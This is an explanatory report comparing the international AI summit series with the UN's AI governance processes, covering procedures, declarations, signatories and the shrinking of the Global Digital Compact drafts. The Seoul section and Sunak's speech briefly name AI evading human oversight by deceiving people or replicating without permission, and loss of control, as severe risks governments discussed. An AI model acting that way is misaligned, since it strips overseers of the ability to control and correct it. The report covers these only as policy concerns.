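# The UN Summit of the Future and the international AI summits as venues for AI governance

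## The two sets of meetings and what they can decide

Since November 2023, governments have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at two sets of international meetings. The older set is the AI summit series, hosted by a different country each time: the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in 2025 and India in New Delhi in 2026, with Switzerland to follow in Geneva in June 2027. The other set belongs to the United Nations (UN) and grew out of the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in New York in September 2024, where UN member states adopted the non-binding Pact for the Future. In an annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, they committed to setting up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI open to every state. The panel, called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific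 Panel), has 40 experts, who assess evidence and do not prescribe policy. The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), was first held in Geneva in July 2026.

Neither set of meetings can make law, so governments and companies can ignore a summit declaration or a UN resolution on AI without breaking any legal duty. But the two sets use different procedures to agree on their texts, which affects who takes part, how firm the wording is and how much a signature means.

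### How a host-led summit works

The AI summit series has no charter, no fixed membership and no permanent secretariat. A government offers to host a summit, then decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and controls the draft of the closing declaration.

The British government used that freedom fully. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, announced the Bletchley summit in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023 and said it would aim to pre-empt the risks of the most advanced AI models (UN News, *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). The Assembly had no say in that subject, which came out of British politics. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government began to doubt that its light-touch approach to AI was enough, and the summit was part of its response. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to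 Tomorrow* that a House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in 2018. They also point out that Britain lacks the direct influence of the United States over the AI industry, the market power of the European Union (EU) and the economic weight of China. Convening a meeting is one of the few ways such a country can set the terms of a global discussion.

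Switzerland's path to hosting the 2027 summit illustrates how the role of host passes between countries. In January 2026 the Swiss cabinet confirmed that it wanted to host. Its ministries had by then prepared the bid with India, the next host, and secured the funding, and the final decision was due at the Delhi summit, according to BAKOM's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release from the Swiss communications office. President Guy Parmelin then announced Geneva as the venue in New Delhi, with the United Arab Emirates already lined up for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. By August the Swiss government had chosen two priorities, prosperity from AI and its trustworthy and safe use, and had put Fabiola Gianotti in charge, as BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) records. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute,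 but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results, according to a federal release carried by Berufsbildung Schweiz.

At the end of a summit, each government decides whether to sign the declaration, and a refusal does not block the text. The United States and the United Kingdom attended the Paris summit but declined to sign its statement, which was still issued after 58 other countries signed.

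This gives a host who wants many signatories a reason to write a text that few governments could object to. India delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to gather more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The United States signed this time, even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Aletihad (2026) reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that the text was harmless to AI companies, and called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Her view of the companies is open to argument, but a government that signs a day after rejecting global governance probably does not think its signature commits it to much.

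### How the General Assembly works

The General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. On a large text such as the Global Digital Compact, the Assembly's president appoints two countries (here Sweden and Zambia) to lead the negotiations, and delegates bargain over the wording for months. The Assembly then adopts the resolution by consensus unless a state asks for a vote. In a vote, a resolution needs a simple majority on most subjects and a two-thirds majority on those the UN Charter treats as important.

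A state that dislikes a paragraph of a UN resolution can still let the resolution pass by consensus and put its reservations on record, as several did with the Pact for the Future. Governments have to opt in to be counted as supporters of a host-led summit's text, whereas at the General Assembly they are counted unless they opt out. The "193 states" said to support a UN text therefore include many that merely did not object.

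Assembly resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations that do not bind member states. The Assembly does have authority over the UN itself, because it controls the budget and can create new bodies and tell them what to do. It established the UN Scientific Panel this way in August 2025, through resolution 79/325, and the Panel's leaders now brief the Assembly up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript of one such briefing. The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations, as it did for cybercrime. It adopted the cybercrime convention in December 2024, but a convention binds only the states that ratify it. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework on the risks of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

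The Global Dialogue is also a UN meeting, but its participants do not negotiate a text. A member state and an outside participant, such as a company or a civil society group, jointly chair each thematic discussion, and the points raised go to the meeting's two co-chairs for their summary, according to a United Nations transcript on the format. The Scientific Panel presents its annual report there, as UN Geneva (2025) explained when the UN launched both bodies. More than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, came to the first session, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In their summary, the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence", in the words of UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The summary is the co-chairs' account of what they heard, and governments cannot be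 held to it because none has agreed to it.

Some people had hoped for more from the Dialogue. Six months before the session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap, whose annexes would include a common framework for testing frontier models.

The Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 fits neither pattern neatly. Barbados and the UN co-hosted the one-day meeting outside the General Assembly. Switzerland calls Geneva the fifth summit, so it does not count Bridgetown as part of the summit series. The meeting issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), and Guterres urged states to develop a framework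 for managing AI risks within a year.

### The meetings from 2023 to 2027

| Date | Meeting | Host | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 states and the EU |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | 10 states and the EU |
| Sept 2024 | Summit of the Future, New York | UN | Pact for the Future | Consensus (193 members) |
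| Feb 2025 | Paris | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 states |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi | India | New Delhi Declaration | 86 states and 2 organisations |
| July 2026 | Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN | Co-Chairs' Summary | None (not negotiated) |
| Nov 2026 | Bridgetown | Barbados and UN | Bridgetown Call to Action | No count reported |
| June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland | Due | |
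| 2027 | Global Dialogue, New York | UN | Due | |

The last column is a poor measure of support. The low figure for Seoul covers only the leaders who joined a small opening session; ministers from 27 states and the EU signed a second statement the next day. For New Delhi, the table uses the count at the summit's close, from Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit*. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a higher figure of more than 90 countries and organisations, probably because some governments signed late.

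### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), governments singled out systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies that develop them.

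A *safety framework* is a company's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its models and responding to them. It usually centers on a *risk threshold*, a level of capability or danger at which a developer or a government has said it will act. For example, a company might decide that once a model can seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain safeguards. The threshold is the point at which the help becomes serious, and the company needs a way to test whether a model has reached it. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to write such frameworks.

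An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain has renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States has renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to GZERO Media, ten members formed an international network of these institutes in Seoul in May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

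### What counts as an outcome

Officials and commentators use "outcome" to mean four different things, and much of the disagreement over whether a meeting succeeded comes from confusing them.

The most common outcome is an agreed text. Governments negotiate and adopt the wording of some texts, such as the Pact for the Future, while others, such as the document from the Global Dialogue, are summaries that the chairs wrote. An agreed text is easy to verify, since anyone can read it and see who adopted it, but it may change nothing.

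A meeting can also lead to a new institution, such as the UN Scientific Panel or the network of safety institutes. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, in which experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review the evidence on general-purpose AI. Institutions tend to outlast the meetings that created them, and because they have staff and budgets, an observer can check later whether they are still working.

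Companies and states also make promises at these meetings. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best-known example, and the investments that governments and firms announced in Paris are another. Outsiders can check whether a promise was kept if it is specific and has a date, such as "We will publish a safety framework by the next summit", but not if it is as vague as "we will develop AI responsibly".

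The most important outcome is a change in behaviour, such as a company delaying a release because a model failed a test, or a government passing a law it would not otherwise have passed. This is also the hardest outcome to trace to a meeting, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

It is unclear whether the Bletchley summit led governments to set up safety institutes. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco* reports that nations around the world had been setting up their own testing bodies since Bletchley, which is consistent with the summit having caused this. But Ritchie and colleagues treat the British institute and the British summit as two responses to the same worry, which ChatGPT had made urgent. Other governments had seen ChatGPT too, and some of them might have set up institutes without any summit.

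The problem is worse with companies. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, both months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise partly described what they were already doing. Comparing companies that signed with companies that did not would be of limited help, because more careful companies were probably more willing to sign. Laws, customers, competitors and employees also influence the same decisions, most of which are made in private. The best evidence of a meeting's influence would be a company or government taking a burdensome step that it had not planned beforehand and citing the meeting's text as its reason.

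People also judge these outcomes differently because they hold five main views of what the meetings are for. One camp wants a small forum where the governments and companies closest to frontier AI deal with its most severe risks, as at Bletchley and Seoul. Supporters of the UN process think a technology that affects every country needs a forum where every state has a seat, as at the Summit of the Future. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi put access and economic benefit first because they think many countries have more to fear from missing out on AI. The United States, China and Russia treat the meetings as tools of national policy, and each supports or resists them according to its interests. In late 2026 another group, including the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister, began to press for common controls on frontier models. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* covers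 the two leaders' joint call.

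## The case for a small forum on frontier AI safety, as at Bletchley and Seoul

Supporters of a small forum want to address the most severe risks without waiting for every state to agree. Their case rests mainly on how few companies can build frontier AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that international governance of frontier AI can focus on five to ten companies, because training the largest models requires huge data centres and a regular supply of the most advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips involve only one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports. If Belfield is right, a rule that ten companies follow would cover most of the danger. But this depends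 on frontier models staying expensive to build, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found far better algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

The companies need to take part because a government cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer grants access, and in 2023 Britain had no law requiring developers to do so. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford policy memo, adds that the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. Its 30 authors include Belfield, Bengio, researchers at Chinese institutes and two employees of Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would join the forum.

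A small forum can also move quickly. Britain held the Bletchley summit five months after announcing it. UN member states committed to the Global Dialogue in September 2024 and first held it 22 months later.

Velasco and colleagues also argue that no other forum focuses on the most capable AI systems. The UN, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) all discuss AI in general. The claim is slightly overstated, since by the time of Bletchley the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, already had a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. But China is not in the G7, so a summit that included China could still offer something new.

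### Why Britain called the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed the risk AI could pose to human survival and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Sunak announced the summit in June, three months before his deputy presented it to the UN.

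Sunak explained his reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it. He told the public not to lose sleep over that last possibility, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. His main complaint was that only the companies building the models were testing their safety, and he did not want them "marking their own homework" when competition gave them a reason to hurry.

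However, he proposed an AI safety institute and an international meeting rather than a law. He asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The host therefore deliberately kept what followed voluntary.

British officials also kept the subject narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published beforehand, limited the main discussion to two kinds of risk: people misusing advanced AI, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and people losing control of advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international bodies. Officials planned for about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, but about 150 came, including ministers, executives, academics and civil society representatives, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the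 AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

### The decision to invite China

Hawks in Sunak's Conservative Party opposed inviting China. Ritchie and colleagues write that his team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, though nobody knew whether Beijing would accept. Sunak defended the invitation in his October speech, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

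China attended the Bletchley summit and, like the United States, signed its Declaration. In his closing-day speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that those who had wanted China kept out and those who had thought agreement impossible "were wrong". He had a point about the Declaration, but China took part only in the first day's ministerial meeting and was absent when governments discussed testing on the second day.

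### The Bletchley Declaration

The 28 states and the EU agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that these risks arise partly because people do not fully understand the models' capabilities and so find them hard to predict.

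The signatories gave some responsibility to governments, international bodies, companies, civil society and academia. They placed a heavier share on frontier developers, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report, and to develop "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that national approaches may differ.

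The Declaration also goes beyond the summit's official scope. It has passages on bias, privacy, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries, which probably made it easier for governments as different as those of Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United States to sign. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

### The understanding on testing

On 2 November, leaders and senior representatives of ten states and the EU met in a smaller group with executives from ten companies. The states were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

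Sunak announced that the group had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. In the Chair's Summary, British officials wrote that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models.

The text from the session itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. They accepted that developers and others need to assess the risks of new models rigorously before and after deployment, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that models built in their countries get outside evaluations. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, and to share results with countries where a model will be used, if they can do so securely. The text does not commit companies to hand over models before release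 or cover what should happen if a model does badly in a test. It is a chair's statement, so nobody signed it. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding.

Some testing followed. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that his company gave the British institute access to its model for testing and that the institute immediately ran tests on a large scale. He had expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong". His remarks are good evidence that the institute was competent and that Anthropic cooperated, but he spoke only about Anthropic and did not mention any release that changed because of a test.

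According to the Chair's Summary, some participants also suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before deploying them, with the models presumed dangerous until then. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, and several expected voluntary promises to need a legal basis eventually. The participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France. So even in a small forum, governments quickly agreed on a description of the danger but postponed the measures that would have constrained developers.

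### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, six months after the first. On 21 May President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a virtual session for leaders. According to the UK government's official programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts asked a limited number of participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. Ministers met in person in Seoul on 22 May.

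The ten states and the EU that had joined the Bletchley testing session also agreed to the Seoul Declaration. In the text, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". They supported creating more safety institutes and said in an annex that they wanted an international network for the science of AI safety. They also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

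The Seoul Ministerial Statement has more signatories (27 states and the EU) and is more specific about danger. Ministers described two capabilities that could pose severe risks without adequate safeguards: meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

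The ministers' text, which had 28 parties, covers the risks in more detail than the leaders' text, which had 11. This complicates the claim that smaller groups get more done, although ministers and their officials may have had more time for detail than heads of government on a video call. A group's size matters less if its members are willing to be specific, but it is much easier to accept a plan to identify thresholds than an actual threshold.

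| Text | Parties | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 Nov 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Signed |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2 Nov 2023 | 10 states, the EU and 10 companies | Not in the session |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Not in the session |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Attended, did not sign |

China is missing from both Seoul texts, for different reasons. Ritchie and colleagues write that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration, but *The AI Seoul Summit*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, says the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is more significant, because China attended the ministers' sessions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications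 (2024) listed it among the governments present but not among those that adopted the statement. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of adopters, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

The published texts do not explain China's decision. China signed the Paris statement the following year, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the company commitments in Seoul, so the decision was not a lasting break with the summits. Still, it weakens the strongest argument for a small forum, which is that it can bring together everyone who builds frontier AI. At the second summit, the government of one of the two leading AI powers signed neither of the main texts.

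The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to Bletchley's focus on safety. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual among the many international meetings on AI. Attendance also fell, although CSIS thought that natural for what the organisers had billed as a "mini summit".

### Who was missing from the room

Bletchley included 28 states and left out the other 165 members of the UN. The EU represented 21 of those, but the other 144 had no one there representing their governments. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states that attended. The chair's summary records a concern that developing countries may have little access to the technology needed to build AI but will still feel its effects.

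Defenders can fairly reply that the Declaration's signatories, China and India among them, govern more than half of the world's people. But that reply does not apply to the testing understanding, whose participants included neither China nor India, and no country in Africa or Latin America. At Bletchley, Britain did offer poorer countries an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support responsible AI in Africa. But such aid does not give those countries a say over which models are safe enough to release.

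Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society organisations wrote to Sunak that it had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the organisations behind the letter. They accused a few corporations of trying to shape the rules, and called the summit a "closed-door event" in a passage reproduced by UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions.

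The guest list only partly supports the charge. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) includes AI Now itself, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from biased AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Some critics were therefore present, but workers and people affected by automated decisions had far fewer representatives than governments and companies did.

The concern about corporate influence is harder to dismiss. Three chief executives had urged Sunak to lead a summit before he announced one, and the testing plan depended on access that the companies were free to refuse. Sunak boasted that AI companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models". His government therefore had a reason to avoid upsetting them.

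Keeping the companies out of Bletchley would not have removed that pressure, because their influence comes mostly from their money and their control of the technology. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the developers of powerful AI, and Labour promised such rules in its 2024 election manifesto. After Labour won, Kyle became technology secretary and spoke of needing "a sense of humility" towards companies that were outspending the British state on innovation. Ritchie and colleagues were still waiting for the rules in 2025.

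### Present harms and future dangers

The organisations behind the letter also called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. Amnesty International UK warned against "alarmist narratives" and pointed to governments that adopt AI as a technical fix for social problems. It argued that in practice these systems are often a way to cut costs, and that they worsen punitive policies against marginalised people.

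The British government replied that other forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of European states), already dealt with present harms. This is a reasonable division of labour, and present harms arguably received the stronger legal response. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy at the time, while Bletchley produced nothing binding on catastrophic risks.

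But the critics were also complaining about political attention, which treaty negotiations rarely get. Bletchley brought together heads of government and the chief executives of leading AI companies for two days, and the hosts told them to focus on misuse and loss of control. Participants raised present harms anyway. According to the Chair's Summary, they wanted governments to tackle these with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and noted that the two efforts are compatible.

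Calling a danger speculative is also a poor argument for ignoring it. Governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear accidents before they happen, and a government that waits for a catastrophic misuse of AI before it prepares will have waited too long. The better objection questions how much of leaders' limited attention should go to severe but uncertain risks while people are already suffering from less severe ones. Bletchley's organisers answered by setting up a separate meeting for the severe risks, which settles the question only if the less severe risks get a comparable meeting.

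### A core track and an open track

Velasco and colleagues accept much of the criticism about exclusion. They write that a small group looks elitist and that deciding which countries count as leaders in AI is not straightforward. But they expect a meeting open to every country to reach weaker decisions, so they propose splitting the summit series into two tracks.

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. Countries would qualify on criteria such as technical capabilities, legal authority over frontier developers, concentration of expert talent or regulatory frameworks, and members would review these criteria periodically. Leading companies would take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover how AI can serve the public interest. It would include many more countries, and the host would set the agenda.

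To some extent, the first two summits already worked this way, with a large group of ministers and a small group of leaders. The main difference is who sits in the small group. The memo's possible Track 1 has 15 states and the EU: the participants in the Bletchley testing session plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates.

Adding China would fill the biggest gap in the small forum that Britain and South Korea ran, but it would make cooperation on testing harder. At Bletchley, governments expected to work on evaluations with others that had "aligned interests". Tests of whether AI models can help with cyber attacks or biological weapons can produce results that a government would not want a rival to see. A Track 1 that included China might therefore agree on general principles and leave the most sensitive testing to a smaller group of allies, much as happened in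 2023.

The proposal also gives Track 1 countries considerable power over Track 2. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host, and they would choose the hosts. They would also run the steering committee, which could propose which countries to invite to Track 2. The Track 1 list includes no African or Latin American country. It also omits Switzerland, which under these rules could not have offered Geneva for 2027, even though Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues that keep the major AI powers involved.

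They recommend regular contact with the UN, such as aligning meeting schedules and sharing information, to make the series more legitimate. A government outside Track 1 could then comment in New York or Geneva on the core group's work, but would still have no part in the decisions.

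## The case for a forum of all states, as at the Summit of the Future

A few countries build the most advanced AI, but people almost everywhere use it and can suffer when it goes wrong. Supporters of the UN process therefore think every government should help write the rules, rather than only comment on other governments' decisions.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, is the fullest statement of this view. Guterres set up the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023. The UN chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, and no member had to agree with every point in the report.

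The members argued partly from fairness. They wrote that whole regions had no part in international talks on AI, and that nothing could justify leaving so many decisions to a concentrated technology industry. They also argued that rules with geographical gaps work badly, because countries may compete by lowering their standards and a criminal in one country can misuse a model trained in another.

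The practical argument conflicts with Belfield's view that governments can focus on five to ten companies. If he is right, a signature from a country with no AI industry would add little. The Advisory Body has a stronger argument about what happens after release, when people in any country may use or misuse a model. The argument from fairness does not depend on the number of companies, because a government can accept that ten companies matter most and still object to their home countries deciding what risks everyone else will face.

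### The count of 118 countries

To find out who was missing, the Advisory Body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 UN member states were party to each:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
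- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

A country counted as a party to an initiative if it had endorsed the text. Membership of the EU or the African Union was not enough by itself. By this measure, seven countries were party to all seven initiatives and 118 were party to none.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
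|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The choice of initiatives had a large effect on these numbers. Because the sample includes a G7 statement, only the seven G7 members could have been party to every initiative, and all seven were. The G20 and the OECD also restrict their membership. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, as it acknowledged in a footnote. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, calls those two resolutions the first truly global efforts towards regulating AI at the UN. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, so including them would have reduced the number of countries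 with no involvement to almost zero.

The figure of 118 is therefore good evidence of exclusion from AI initiatives outside the UN, several of them run by small groups of states, and the regional split is stark. But signing a text is only a rough indication of influence over it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda count as parties because they signed the Bletchley Declaration, though they had no part in the session on testing.

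Draft slides about the count from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, list nine of the 118 countries among the top 60 AI nations. Most of the missing countries probably have little AI development to regulate, as a supporter of a small forum could point out, but this is much less true of AI use.

### What the Advisory Body recommended

The Advisory Body's seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a standards exchange. The panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The dialogue would meet twice a year, and governments could use it to tell each other about serious AI incidents. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, because the organisations that write technical standards do not agree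 on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean.

Poorer countries would also get help with the resources AI requires. The members noted that developing countries host none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models, though they warned that this was a rough indicator. They proposed a network of centres to share expertise, computing power and data, a global fund to pay for access, and a framework of common principles for training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support this work.

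They also considered a stronger institution, with powers to monitor AI and enforce rules, but did not propose one. They wrote that this judgement might change if the risks became more acute. They did not ask governments to give up the AI summits. In their diagram of the whole system, the UN is an "enabling connector" between the summits, the OECD, the G7 and other groups.

The Advisory Body argued that AI needs global rules, but it mostly recommended ways for governments to talk, learn and share resources. Its members cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions. They may have been right, because states later rejected or diluted most of even these modest proposals.

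### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Global Digital Compact

Guterres proposed the Summit of the Future in his September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. He wanted world leaders to agree on how to handle problems that no country could solve alone, and he suggested a Global Digital Compact to cover technology. This was more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and AI was one topic among many. The Pact for the Future eventually contained 56 actions on subjects including hunger, nuclear weapons and reform of the Security Council.

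Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, while Germany and Namibia led those on the Pact, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*. The preparations were open to outsiders. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides, reports 15 meetings with over 5,000 participants from February 2023 onwards, and more than 400 written contributions from over 6,000 organisations.

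The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, dated 1 April 2024, was ambitious about AI. The scientific panel would report every six months and give early warning of dangers if necessary. The yearly dialogue would include experts from AI safety institutes and promote safety standards developed through the AI summits, so the UN would have extended the work of those smaller meetings to every other state. The draft also proposed a Global Fund for AI, to open in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions.

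Most of this disappeared within four months. The United Nations' revised *Global Digital Compact* of 15 May dropped the early warnings and the link to the summits, and replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts. AUDRi, a digital rights campaign, objected in its *Update on negotiations for the Global Digital Compact* that this would "largely be a member-state affair". The United Nations' second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, restored the dialogue as a meeting of member states to which others could only contribute. It also dropped the fund's target. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) noted that governments would now promote scientific "understanding" of AI instead of scientific "consensus". That is a weaker aim, because a consensus among scientists is harder for a government to dismiss.

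By the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) of 11 July, the text no longer required the panel to publish reports, and a request for "innovative financing options" had replaced the fund. Sharing best practices had replaced the goal of compatible safety standards and risk management. But companies and civil society groups could again take part in the dialogue.

| Version (2024) | Scientific panel | Meeting | Global Fund | The UN's role |
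|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months, early warnings | Yearly, with safety institutes and outside experts | $100 million target | "Central" |
| First revision, 15 May | Reports, no interval given | Yearly, government experts | $100 million to start | "Vital" |
| Second revision, 26 June | Yearly reports | Yearly, member states | No amount | "Critical" |
| Third revision, 11 July | No duty to report | Governments and others, no interval given | Replaced by "financing options" | "Important" |
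| Adopted text, 22 September | No duty to report | Governments and others, no interval given | Voluntary "financing options" | "Important" |

Sweden and Zambia put the third revision of the Global Digital Compact under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Objectors on 16 July included the EU and the Group of 77 (G77), a large bloc of developing countries, according to the Global Radar blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). Negotiators then produced a fourth revision, and the UN technology envoy's office held open consultations on it on 22 August. DNSRF, an internet research group, still complained in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* of bartering "behind closed doors".

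The drafts do not show which governments demanded which cuts. Critics cited in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* say that the text became increasingly vague because negotiators needed a broad consensus. Their explanation fits the pattern in the table, and this vagueness is the main drawback of giving every state a say. However, states restored some of the lost detail in 2025, when they negotiated the terms of the panel and the dialogue and agreed on a yearly report and a yearly meeting.

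### Russia's amendment

Adoption of the Pact was in doubt until the summit opened on 22 September 2024. ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision* reports that Guterres had prepared three speeches: one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear.

Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, opened the session by proposing an amendment to the Pact. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) lists Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Russia complained that the negotiations had lacked transparency and violated the sovereign equality of states. According to the United Nations (2024), the amendment would have ruled out intervention in matters of national sovereignty and put talks between governments first, reducing the role of companies and civil society. It was aimed at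 the Pact as a whole, not the passages on AI.

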